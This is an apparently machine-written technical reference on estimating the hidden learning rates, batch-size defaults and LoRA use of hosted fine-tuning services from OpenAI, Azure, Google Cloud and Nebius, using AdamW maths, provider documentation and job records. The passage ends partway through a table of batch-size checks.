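# Inferring the hidden optimizer settings of hosted fine-tuning services

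## What a hosted fine-tuning job hides and what it returns

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, chosen to teach it something specific such as a tone of voice, a file format or a body of facts. In hosted fine-tuning, the company that owns the model trains it on a customer's data using its own machines, and never releases the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model). The customer uploads a file, chooses a few settings and, when training finishes, receives a name to use when sending queries to the new model.

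The company hides many of the settings that affect the result. Customers usually control only a multiplier on the learning rate, which sets how far each weight moves at each update. They can't see how the rate changes during the run, which optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) the company uses, or whether it trains the whole model or a small add-on. Researchers who experiment on these services have to infer these settings from what the job returns, which requires knowing exactly what a job does.

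### One job, from file to model

OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, for example, requires a text file with one conversation per line and at least ten lines. Each conversation contains a user's message and the answer the model should give. The service splits the text into tokens, or word fragments, and shortens any example over a limit, which OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* lists as 65,536 tokens for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. It cuts from the end of the example, where the answer usually is, so an overlong example can lose the answer it was meant to teach.

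Not every token counts towards the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The user's message normally serves as context only, and a customer can also switch off a particular answer in a longer conversation by giving it a "weight" of 0. Over the tokens that do count, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} a_{i,t}\,\log p_w\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

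In this formula, $w$ stands for all the weights, $i$ runs over the examples, $x_i$ is the prompt of example $i$, $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of its answer, and $y_{i,<t}$ are the answer tokens before that one. The model with weights $w$ gives the correct token probability $p_w$. The mask $a_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for the rest, and $N$ is the number of tokens that count. With natural logarithms, a correct token given probability 0.5 adds 0.693 to the sum, and one given 0.99 adds 0.010. The reported loss, the number the service sends back, may differ from this plain average. Jobs whose final loss is known in advance can reveal such a difference.

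The service then groups the examples into batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, a list of how steeply and in which direction the loss changes as each weight changes. Each batch produces one update to the weights, called a step, and each full pass through the file is an epoch. Training on $n$ examples in batches of $B$ for $E$ epochs therefore takes about $En/B$ steps. OpenAI's example of a finished job had 10 epochs and a batch size of 1. The total number of steps isn't in the job's record, but a file needs at least ten lines, which implies at least 100 steps.

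### The update

The usual optimizer for language models is AdamW. At step $t$, with gradient $g_t$, it does the following to every weight separately:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\, w_{t-1}\right)$$

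The first line computes two running averages, $m_t$ of the gradient and $v_t$ of its square. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, both between 0 and 1, set how slowly past gradients lose their influence on these averages. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. The second line corrects this, with $\beta_1^t$ meaning $\beta_1$ to the power $t$. In the third line, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero.

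The learning rate is itself a product, which it helps to write out:

$$\eta_t = b \cdot k \cdot s_t$$

The base learning rate $b$ is the company's internal step size, and the customer sets the learning-rate multiplier $k$. The schedule $s_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that changes over the run. In many schedules, $s_t$ rises from near 0 to 1 during an initial warmup and then falls.

Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ has two consequences, both shown in *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014), the paper that introduced AdamW's predecessor. First, a weight moves by at most roughly the learning rate in one step, so 100 steps at a rate of 2e-5 can shift it by at most about 0.002, ignoring weight decay. Second, multiplying all gradients by a constant changes nothing, because the constant cancels between $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$. A company could therefore multiply its loss by a thousand and train exactly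 the same model, as long as $\epsilon$ stays negligible and no other rule depends on the size of the gradient.

The formula above is the newer of two forms of weight decay. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced AdamW, multiplied the decay by the schedule but not by the learning rate. The newer form multiplies it by both. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives this newer form and puts the usual coefficient at 0.01. PyTorch, a widely used software library, also uses it, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) points out that the decay there enters only as the product of the learning rate and the coefficient. At a learning rate of 2e-5 and a coefficient of 0.01, each step shrinks a weight by two parts in ten million in the newer form, and by one part in a hundred in the original with the schedule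 at 1 (calculated here). Over 100 steps, decay in the newer form removes two parts in 100,000, which a customer probably couldn't detect from outside.

### Training an adapter instead

A company need not train all the weights, which is full fine-tuning. It may use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k'$ columns, the model uses

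$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k'$ columns. The inner dimension $r$ is the rank, which sets how many numbers the job trains, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in the original, or 0.8% (a calculation). $A$ starts with random entries and $B$ with zeros. Their product is therefore zero at the outset, and the first step starts from exactly the model that the company already sells. The optimizer then applies the AdamW update to $A$ and $B$ and leaves $W$ alone.

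A learning rate of 1e-4 could be ordinary or drastic, depending on whether the service uses LoRA or full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by John Schulman and the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, swept learning rates on 14 open-weight Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Preliminary evidence put the ratio nearer fifteen for short runs of around 100 steps or fewer.

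### What the customer sees

OpenAI's technical reference *Create fine-tuning job* lists every field a customer can fill in and every field the service returns. The settings fall into three groups.

| The customer sets | The service reports | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, training file, validation file | Batch size, epochs and multiplier that the service chose when the customer left them on "auto" | Base learning rate |
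| Which answers count towards the loss | Seed, if the service generated one | Schedule, including any warmup |
| Batch size (1 to 256) | Number of billable tokens in training | Optimizer, its constants and weight decay |
| Epochs (1 to 50) | Step number of each checkpoint | Full fine-tuning or LoRA |
| Learning-rate multiplier (any number above 0) | | For LoRA: rank, $\alpha$, starting scale of $A$, which matrices have adapters |
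| Seed for the random choices | | Exact form of the loss and of its average |

The first two columns overlap. If a customer leaves the batch size on "auto", the record of the waiting job shows "auto", and the record of the finished job shows a number, called a resolved setting. Other companies divide the settings differently, and some publish values that OpenAI doesn't.

A job returns four things. The first is the job record, which contains the reported settings, the start and finish times, the status and any error. The second is a series of measurements. Tessl's *fine tuning*, a third-party copy of the definitions in OpenAI's software kit, lists these as the step number, the training loss, the mean token accuracy (the share of tokens the model predicts correctly), and the same loss and accuracy on validation data, which the customer holds out of training.

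The downloaded file of these measurements can be confusing. In *Fine Tune GPT-3.5 Results File*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user had files of 96, 1,200 and 1,500 lines and asked why the last did not have 12,000. Another user guessed that each line represents a batch. Dividing 12,000 by 1,500 gives eight, which would fit batches of eight examples, but neither the guess nor this calculation comes from OpenAI. The validation accuracy column was empty, which the reply attributed to missing validation data.

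The third thing the job returns is a set of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at the end of each epoch. OpenAI keeps those from the last three epochs. The fourth is the finished model. Customers can query it or a saved checkpoint like any other model on the service, but they can't access the weights to subtract the old ones from the new. With an open-weight model, that subtraction would answer most of the question of which optimizer settings were used, and it would take an afternoon.

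### Many settings, one observation

A setting is identifiable if different values would produce different observations. If two values lead to the same loss curve, checkpoints and answers from the finished model, the customer cannot tell from that evidence which one the service used, even by repeating the job.

The multiplier gives the simplest case. Suppose one service has a base learning rate of 1e-5 and a customer sets the multiplier to 2, while a second service has a base rate of 2e-5 and the customer sets 1. Model, data, seed and everything else are the same, and the schedule is constant. Follow a single weight that starts at 0.5 and has a gradient of 0.003 on the first batch. On the first step the corrected averages are just the gradient and its square, so their ratio is 1 and the gradient part of the update equals the learning rate. With a weight decay of 0.01 in the newer form:

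| | First service | Second service |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate × multiplier | 1e-5 × 2 | 2e-5 × 1 |
| Learning rate | 2e-5 | 2e-5 |
| Change from the gradient | −0.00002 | −0.00002 |
| Change from the decay | −0.0000001 | −0.0000001 |
| Weight after the step | 0.4999799 | 0.4999799 |

The two runs start the second step, and every later step, with the same weights and the same averages, so they are identical throughout. This result is calculated, and it assumes that the multiplier has no effect other than multiplication.

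Customers know their own multiplier, but they can divide it out to find the base rate only after measuring the product of the two in absolute units. Running the same job at multipliers of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 shows how the result responds to relative changes in the rate, but it doesn't reveal the absolute rates, because a model with half the base rate and twice the sensitivity to it would produce the same curve. Fixing the scale requires outside information, such as a reference run, in which the experimenter trains an open-weight model with known settings and compares the result with the hosted job. The estimate then depends on an assumption about how closely the open model resembles the closed one.

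With LoRA, even the product can become unidentifiable. Hu and colleagues noted that, under Adam, tuning $\alpha$ is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate if the starting values are scaled to match. Thinking Machines worked out the exact rule for Adam with $\epsilon = 0$. Of four settings (the constant $\alpha$, the starting scale of $A$, and separate learning rates for $A$ and $B$), two are redundant. The rule implies that an adapter with $\alpha = 32$ and a learning rate of 1e-4 trains exactly like one with $\alpha = 8$, starting entries in $A$ twice as large, and a learning rate of 2e-4. In Thinking Machines' own runs, the loss curves for different ranks were so close early in training that the staff suspected a bug. The curves separated later, so the rank is identifiable in principle, but a small job may end before the difference shows.

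Learning-rate schedules are also hard to infer from the finished model alone. A constant rate of 1e-5 and a rate that falls linearly from 2e-5 to zero add up to about the same total over a run, so if the gradients keep pointing in the same direction, the two runs end with nearly the same model. The loss at each step can distinguish them, but only if the differences are larger than the random variation between runs. OpenAI warns that, in rare cases, even two jobs with the same seed and settings may produce different results.

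The hidden settings matter most when an experiment gives a negative result. If a team trains a hosted model on documents that ought to change some behaviour and the behaviour stays the same, the documents may have no such effect, or the weights may have barely moved. OpenAI's guide generally advises adding an epoch or two if the model does not follow its training data closely enough, and raising the learning-rate multiplier if training does not seem to converge. This helps a customer ship a product, but it does not show how strongly the first job trained the model. Repeating the experiment on another model leaves the same uncertainty, because a multiplier of 1 may mean quite different learning rates on the two models, and the factor of ten between LoRA and full fine-tuning adds to the possible difference. OpenAI's customers will soon have to fine-tune elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*,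 the company closed fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027, and will keep existing fine-tuned models available only until it retires their base models.

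## What providers document about their defaults

OpenAI once published enough about its fine-tuning service for a customer to calculate the absolute learning rate. Its later documentation leaves the rate undefined, and Google describes its service in a similar way. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud, still publishes the old definition on one page and the newer description on another. Documentation is free, so it makes sense to read it thoroughly before paying for a probe job, a small fine-tuning job with data designed to reveal a hidden setting.

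### OpenAI's rules for GPT-3

OpenAI's first fine-tuning service, which closed in January 2024, trained the GPT-3 models ada, babbage, curie and davinci. OpenAI set the fine-tuning learning rate to the pretraining learning rate times a multiplier that the customer could choose. The multiplier defaulted to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the batch size. OpenAI recommended trying values from 0.02 to 0.2 and noted that larger learning rates tend to work better with larger batches. It did not publish which batch sizes led to which default.

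OpenAI's default batch size was about 0.2% of the examples in the file, up to a maximum of 256. A user quotes this rule from the company's source code in *Why is the default batch size set to 1 for fine-tuning*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The rule implies that most files took about 500 steps per epoch (calculated here). For example, a file of 1,000 examples had batches of 2, and a file of 50,000 had batches of 100. The exceptions were files of fewer than 500 examples, where 0.2% is less than one, and files of more than 128,000, where the maximum applied. With the default of four epochs, a typical job ran for about 2,000 steps.

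Prompt tokens also counted towards the loss, with a default weight of 0.01 against 1 for each answer token. A 1,000-token prompt therefore had the same total weight as a 10-token answer (1,000 × 0.01 = 10 × 1). OpenAI's current list of settings doesn't include this weight, so OpenAI either dropped the rule or still applies it without documenting it.

Turning the multipliers into learning rates requires the pretraining rate. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, give 0.6e-4, or 6e-5, for the model with 175 billion parameters. Multiplication then gives these rates (calculated here):

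| Default multiplier | Rate if the base is the published 6e-5 | Rate if the base is the final pretraining rate, 6e-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3e-6 | 3e-7 |
| 0.1 | 6e-6 | 6e-7 |
| 0.2 | 1.2e-5 | 1.2e-6 |

The middle column, 3e-6 to 1.2e-5, is the natural reading, but it assumes that by the pretraining rate OpenAI meant the published peak. Brown and colleagues lowered the rate to a tenth of that peak during pretraining, and someone who thinks of fine-tuning as a continuation of pretraining might start from the lower value, as in the right-hand column. A customer could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten even with the formula, a published rate and three known multipliers. The calculation also assumes that davinci was the 175-billion-parameter model in the paper.

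The same multiplier also meant different learning rates on different models. Brown and colleagues pretrained their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, at 6e-4, ten times the rate for the largest. A customer who found a good multiplier on a small, cheap model and reused it on davinci would have trained davinci at a much lower absolute rate.

### A scaling factor without a base

OpenAI introduced a new fine-tuning service in August 2023, and its reference at first listed only one training setting, the number of epochs. In *Fine-tuning API hyperparameters*, another forum thread, a user pointed out that OpenAI's guide still offered the multiplier and the batch size. Someone replied that the reference was up to date and that OpenAI now handled the other settings internally. But the user who had asked about batch sizes in *Why is the default batch size set to 1 for fine-tuning* reported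 setting a batch size of 10 and a multiplier of 0.0001, and seeing far fewer steps in the loss plot. If that report is right, the service accepted settings that its reference did not list.

OpenAI later restored the multiplier to its reference with a new definition. It now calls the multiplier a "scaling factor for the learning rate", and the default is "auto". In the notation $\eta_t = b \cdot k \cdot s_t$, this describes $k$ but not the base learning rate $b$. The old definition tied $b$ to a quantity that OpenAI had published for at least some models. Under the new one, OpenAI could change $b$ and the reference would still be accurate.

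The rule for choosing defaults has also become vaguer. OpenAI recommends leaving the settings alone on a first run so that it can choose them "based on dataset size", but gives no percentage or list of possible multipliers. In the forum thread *Finetuning*, someone who appears to speak for OpenAI says that its research team checked that the defaults work well in many cases, and that the ideal values vary between models even when the data stay the same. That is a reason not to reuse one model's multiplier for another, but it doesn't help in finding the learning rate.

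In *Learning Rate Multiplier Values*, a forum user warns against assuming that "auto" means 1 and shows the record of a GPT-3.5 Turbo job with a multiplier of 2. Under the old definition, that job would have run at twice the pretraining rate, and its multiplier is ten times the highest default for GPT-3. OpenAI may have changed the base rate, or switched to LoRA, which works best at much higher rates than full fine-tuning, or both. The documentation isn't enough to tell which.

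### Four services compared

Other companies document different parts of the process. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its cloud, Azure, and describes how to fine-tune them in a how-to guide, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, and a technical reference, *Create a fine-tuning job*. Google fine-tunes its Gemini models for customers and covers the settings in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* and *Tuning API*. Nebius, a cloud company that fine-tunes open-weight models such as Llama 3.1, publishes a much longer list of settings in *How to fine-tune your custom model*.

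| Setting | OpenAI | Microsoft (Azure) | Google Cloud (Gemini) | Nebius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Multiplier, default "auto" | Multiplier, recommended range 0.02 to 0.2 | Multiplier, default 1 | Absolute value, default 1e-5 |
| What the multiplier scales | Not stated | Pretraining rate in the guide, not stated in the reference | A "recommended" rate, no number | No multiplier |
| Automatic or default batch size | "auto", no rule given | 0.2% of examples, at most 256 | No setting listed | 8 |
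| Full fine-tuning or adapter | Not stated | LoRA, rank not stated | Adapter, size 1, 4, 8 or 16 | Customer's choice, full by default |
| Warmup | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Share of all steps, default 0 |
| Weight decay | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Default 0 |
| Limit on gradient size | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Default 1 |
| Schedule after warmup | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
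| Optimizer | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the four providers names its optimizer. AdamW is a sensible starting point, but it remains an assumption in any estimate that relies on the size of an AdamW step.

Microsoft's documents conflict on the learning rate multiplier. Its guide for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 repeats OpenAI's GPT-3 rules almost word for word, applying the multiplier to the pretraining learning rate and recommending values from 0.02 to 0.2. Its technical reference uses OpenAI's newer wording and doesn't state which rate is multiplied. A code sample on its developer blog (Microsoft, 2026) sets the multiplier to 1.0, five times the top of the recommended range, with a batch size of 1 and three epochs. Under the guide's definition, that job would fine-tune a finished model at its full pretraining rate. It seems more likely that the guide's range is left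 over from OpenAI's rules for GPT-3.

Microsoft's older guide, *Getting started with LLM fine-tuning*, gives the same range and says that the multiplier has a minor effect compared with the number of epochs and the batch size. This is hard to reconcile with AdamW, because doubling the learning rate and doubling the number of epochs both double the furthest that a weight can move. The advice could still be right for jobs in which the model has already learned most of what it can from the data, but researchers should not rely on it for short jobs.

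Google Cloud is a little clearer than OpenAI about its default learning rate multiplier, which is always 1. A job with no special settings therefore runs at what Google calls the recommended learning rate. Google doesn't publish that rate or explain whether it changes with the model, the dataset or the adapter size, so two jobs with a multiplier of 1 could run at different rates.

Google also lets the customer choose an adapter size of 1, 4, 8 or 16. According to its tuning guide, a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data. These sizes look like LoRA ranks, though Google doesn't use that term for them. If they are, the largest adapter has sixteen times as many trainable parameters as the smallest (calculated here). A researcher could train the same Gemini model on the same data at sizes 1 and 16 to measure how much adapter size affects the results in a real closed model,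 which OpenAI's and Microsoft's settings don't allow. This proposal is untested, and Google might change the recommended learning rate along with the size, which would confound the result.

Nebius lets customers download the weights it trains, so it does not offer hosted fine-tuning in the strict sense, but its list of settings shows what the other providers leave out. One example is gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose overall size exceeds a limit. AdamW cancels a constant factor applied to all gradients, but clipping can shrink one batch's gradient and leave the next unchanged, so it changes how much each batch counts. If OpenAI clips gradients, the very difficult examples in a probe job that also contains easy ones may change the model less than the learning rate suggests.

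Packing matters even more for small jobs. By default, Nebius may join several short examples into one sequence of up to 8,192 tokens. Suppose a file has 1,000 examples of 100 tokens each. Without packing, batches of 8 give 125 steps per epoch. If the batch size counts packed sequences, a batch of 8 can hold 648 examples, and the epoch takes two steps. Nebius reports the total number of steps, so a user could tell whether the batch size for a given job counts examples or packed sequences.

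A researcher who wants a reference run could buy one from Nebius instead of setting up machines. The peak learning rate, warmup and adapter rank would be known, but the researcher would still have to infer the optimizer and the rest of the schedule from the downloaded weights. Another option is Tinker, sold by Thinking Machines, which lets customers train LoRA adapters on open-weight models. Customers write the training loop themselves, so they choose the learning rate at every step. Amazon Bedrock hosts models from several companies and sets tuning options separately for each model, so one table column can't describe them all.

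### Microsoft's statement about LoRA

OpenAI does not document whether it trains all of a model's weights when fine-tuning. For Azure, Microsoft states, "We use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to fine-tune models." The statement is at the top of a guide that covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the three GPT-4.1 models and several open-weight models, and Microsoft lists no exceptions.

The claim goes back to at least 2024. In *What fine tune method is used under the fine-tune API for gpt-3.5* (2024), a customer asks on Microsoft's forum whether Azure uses LoRA. A Microsoft moderator replies that the documentation doesn't name the method for GPT-3.5 specifically, but that Azure OpenAI uses LoRA. He explains it in nearly the same words as the guide and refers the customer to it, so his answer doesn't independently confirm the claim.

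Microsoft's explanation of the method is loose. According to the guide, LoRA approximates the original matrix with a lower-rank one and trains a smaller subset of important parameters. As Hu and colleagues designed it, LoRA keeps the original matrix in full and learns a low-rank correction with new parameters. Microsoft may have simplified the idea for customers. The general claim can still be accepted, but the loose wording is a reason not to infer technical details from it. Microsoft doesn't give the rank, the scaling constant or a list of the matrices that have adapters.

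The LoRA statement also makes the guide's multiplier range look out of date. If a newer model had the same pretraining rate as the largest GPT-3, multipliers from 0.02 to 0.2 would give rates from 1.2e-6 to 1.2e-5 (calculated here). Those are low for LoRA, whose best rates in Thinking Machines' experiments were much higher. A multiplier of 1, as in Microsoft's code sample, would give 6e-5. OpenAI hasn't published the pretraining rates of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, so this comparison proves nothing about either model, but it is consistent with Microsoft having copied the range from an older service and never revised it.

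Microsoft's statement may also apply to OpenAI's own service. Both companies fine-tune the same models, describe the settings in the same words in their technical references, and keep checkpoints from the last three epochs. OpenAI also has the same practical reason to use adapters, because storing a small correction for each customer is much cheaper than storing a full copy of a large model.

But the shared settings show only that the two services accept the same requests. Nebius's service also accepts jobs sent with OpenAI's software, yet it trains all the weights by default. Microsoft's "we" refers to Microsoft, which runs the training on its own cloud and may use either OpenAI's training code or its own. LoRA is still the better guess for OpenAI, but that guess is based on cost and resemblance, and nothing in OpenAI's documentation confirms it.

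A customer with access to both services could test the link directly, though this proposal is untested. They would train the same model on the same file in both services, with the same seed, batch size, epochs and multiplier, and compare the loss at each step. If the two curves agreed as closely as two repeats on one service, the companies would almost certainly be using the same training code and settings, and Microsoft's statement would apply to the other service too. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the companies might both use LoRA but with different base learning rates, or shuffle the examples in a different order.

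### What documentation can establish

Documentation is good evidence of what a company meant to offer for the models it names on the date of the page, but weaker evidence of what the software did in a particular job, partly because companies make mistakes in it. Google Cloud's instructions for its web console say to enter "the number of steps" in the field for epochs. They also describe the learning-rate multiplier as the step size at each iteration, with a default of 1. Taken literally, that is a learning rate 100,000 times Nebius's default. In Nebius's sample code, the loop meant to wait for a job to finish exits at once if the job is still running and repeats forever if it has finished.

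Outdated text is harder to notice because it doesn't look wrong. OpenAI still lists babbage-002, davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini as examples of models to fine-tune, but its guide gives token limits for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Providers also change their services, as Google did when it limited its tuning parameters in 2025. Researchers should therefore save a dated copy of the relevant pages with each job.

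Some documented rules are easy to check against a finished job's record. Microsoft's rule for automatic batch sizes gives batches of 10 for a file of 5,000 examples. If the record shows another number, the rule is out of date, and the old definition of the multiplier on the same page is less reliable too. The base learning rate can't be checked this way, because no provider of closed models in the table reports it after the job.

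### OpenAI's wind-down

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI notified customers that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. The stages matter to anyone who still hopes to run probe jobs, as do the dates on which OpenAI retires the models underneath:

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New jobs for organizations that have never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organizations that have not queried a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
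| 23 October 2026 | GPT-4.1 nano, and fine-tuned versions of it, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, babbage-002, davinci-002 and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | New jobs for all remaining customers |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with their fine-tuned versions |

The July rule excludes research groups that finished a project in the spring and left their models idle. Customers who still have access will have only eight days between the last possible job and the shutdown of the models. Saved loss curves will remain usable after that, but any test that needs answers from a fine-tuned model must finish by 14 January unless the customer arranges dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers in some cases.

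OpenAI gave notice of the January shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. On the same page, it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Researchers planning a long series of probe jobs may therefore lose a model sooner than the general policy suggests.

OpenAI's notice covers its own platform. As of May 2026, Microsoft offered supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and all three GPT-4.1 models. It also listed o4-mini and, in a private preview, GPT-5, but only for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers. Most probe jobs need example answers that the experimenter has chosen, so those two models are much less useful. Google Cloud's sample code fine-tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is considerably newer than any model OpenAI's remaining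 customers can train.

Azure also lets customers pause a running job on an OpenAI model after at least one step, and saves a working checkpoint once the model passes safety evaluations. This could help researchers infer the hidden learning rate schedule. They could pause identical jobs at different points and query each checkpoint to measure how far training had progressed. If the learning rate starts near zero and rises during a warmup, the earliest checkpoints should barely differ from the original model. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and it would depend on how quickly the service responds to a pause request.

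## What job records reveal about automatic settings

OpenAI doesn't document how its service chooses a batch size or learning rate multiplier, but the record of a finished job includes the values that replaced "auto". By comparing these values across enough jobs of different sizes, a researcher can start to work out the rule.

The forum thread *Learning Rate Multiplier Values* contains a real record, from a job on gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 in November 2023:

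| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Epochs | 9 |
| Batch size | 1 |
| Learning-rate multiplier | 2 |
| Trained tokens | 97,769 |
| Time from creation to finish (calculated) | 57 minutes |

The job trained on about 10,863 tokens per epoch (calculated here). The record doesn't include the number of examples, so the customer has to count the lines in the training file to work out the number of steps.

The record also does not show which numbers the service chose. A multiplier of 2 looks the same whether the customer typed it or left the setting on "auto". A commenter in the thread warns that the automatic value might be 2 or 0.2, depending on the model, the file and the other settings. Anyone studying the defaults therefore needs to save the original request along with the finished record.

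### Values from papers and customers

A few papers report the settings the service chose. *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* (2025) trained OpenAI models to sort software issue reports into bugs, feature requests and questions, mostly with 300 examples per project. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on short stories to see whether it would pick up the characters' habits. *Beyond Agreement* (2024), a study of automated essay scoring, lists the defaults for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table adds values from customers and from an experiment on one-word answers, which the next section describes. A dash marks a missing value.

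| Model | Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Multiplier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | — | 3 | 1 | 2 | *Beyond Agreement* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | 300 | 3 to 10 | 1 | 2 | *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 15,000 | — | 1 (doubtful) | 2 | *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* |
| davinci-002 | 1,700 | — | — | 2 | *Finetuning* |
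| GPT-4o mini | 3,700 | 3 | 7 | 1.8 | A customer's report |
| GPT-4.1 | About 6,000 | 2 | About 8 | — | One-word-answer experiment |
| GPT-4.1 | 7,216 | 1 | 4 | 2 | *Story Imprinting* |

The multiplier is 2 for almost every model and dataset size. The exception is a GPT-4o mini job that used 1.8, although *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* reports 2 for the same model. OpenAI may have changed the default between the two jobs, or the value may depend on the data.

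Many other papers report settings that the researchers chose themselves, which can't be used to infer the defaults. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used a multiplier of 6 and a batch size of 45 on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) took its multiplier of 2 and batch size of 4 from an earlier study. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 32,000 examples with a multiplier of 10 and a batch size of 64. That batch size happens to be exactly 0.2% of the examples, so it could be mistaken for a default and counted as evidence for OpenAI's old rule.

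### Has the multiplier's unit changed?

On the old GPT-3 service, the multiplier scaled the pretraining learning rate, and useful values were well below 1. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tried six values from 0.005 to 0.2 on the largest GPT-3 and chose 0.05. *Taken out of context* (2023) used 0.4, which it described as 40% of the pretraining rate. Under that definition, today's default of 2 would mean twice the pretraining rate, so OpenAI may have changed the base learning rate.

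The default alone is weak evidence that the unit changed, because OpenAI might have kept the unit and decided to train harder. A user's experience in *Finetuning* is more useful. On the old davinci model, a multiplier of 0.16 worked well with 1,700 examples, two epochs and batches of 8. On its replacement, davinci-002, the same multiplier was so small that the model failed to learn even the format of the training data. The automatic value of 2.0 was too large and caused overfitting (the model stuck too closely to its examples). The right multiplier for this task had therefore risen, but by less than a factor of 12.5 (calculated here from 2.0 / 0.16).

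A smaller base learning rate would explain this. OpenAI could, for example, have switched from the peak pretraining rate to the final one, which for GPT-3 was a tenth of the peak. An old multiplier of 0.2 and a new one of 2 would then give the same learning rate.

A switch to LoRA would also explain it, without any change in the base. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate for full fine-tuning, and a multiplier of 2 is ten times the top of the old recommended range. Applied to GPT-3's published peak learning rate of 6e-5, that multiplier gives 1.2e-4 (calculated here). This rate would be drastic for full fine-tuning but is ordinary for an adapter. *Story Imprinting*, for example, trained LoRA adapters on the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 at 1e-4.

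In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained all the weights of GPT-4o with a learning-rate multiplier of 0.2, a tenth of the usual customer default. If their multiplier had the same base as the public one, the roughly tenfold gap would fit customer jobs using LoRA, which needs a higher learning rate. But the researchers may have used different internal software, and their batch size of 64 also affects the best learning rate.

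The LoRA explanation works only if the old service trained all the weights. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) suggests, based on OpenAI's prices, that the GPT-3 service already used LoRA or something similar. If that guess is right, there was no switch to LoRA, and a smaller base model becomes a more likely explanation.

Someone in the forum thread suggested instead that davinci-002 was probably about an eighth of the size of the old davinci. Size alone is a poor explanation, because the smallest GPT-3 model was pretrained at ten times the learning rate of the largest. If davinci-002 followed the same pattern, a multiplier of 0.16 would have given it a higher absolute learning rate than davinci, yet it learned less. It could still have needed an even higher rate, or some other difference could have made it harder to train.

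OpenAI most likely changed the base rate, the training method or both. The records don't show which, and nobody can repeat the comparison because the old service is gone. Researchers therefore shouldn't carry over multipliers from GPT-3 papers or read a multiplier of 2 as twice the pretraining rate.

### Eight examples per batch instead of twelve

The batch sizes are more informative, and they are smaller than OpenAI's old rule of 0.2% of the number of training examples would give. The one-word-answer experiment trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 examples with the default batch size of about 8, while the old rule gives 12. Both reported figures are approximate, but the rule would give 8 only for a file of around 4,000 examples. *Story Imprinting* is even further from the rule, with a batch size of 4 instead of 14.

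The number of epochs seems to be the missing part. The following formula, worked out for this reference, fits all three jobs with more than one example per batch:

$$B = \max\left(1,\ \left\lfloor \frac{nE}{1500} \right\rfloor\right)$$

$n$ is the number of examples, $E$ is the number of epochs, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The service would choose the largest batch size that gives the whole job at least 1,500 steps, or a batch size of 1 if the job is too small for that.

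| Job | 0.2% rule | 1,500-step formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,700 examples, 3 epochs | 7 | 7 | 7 |
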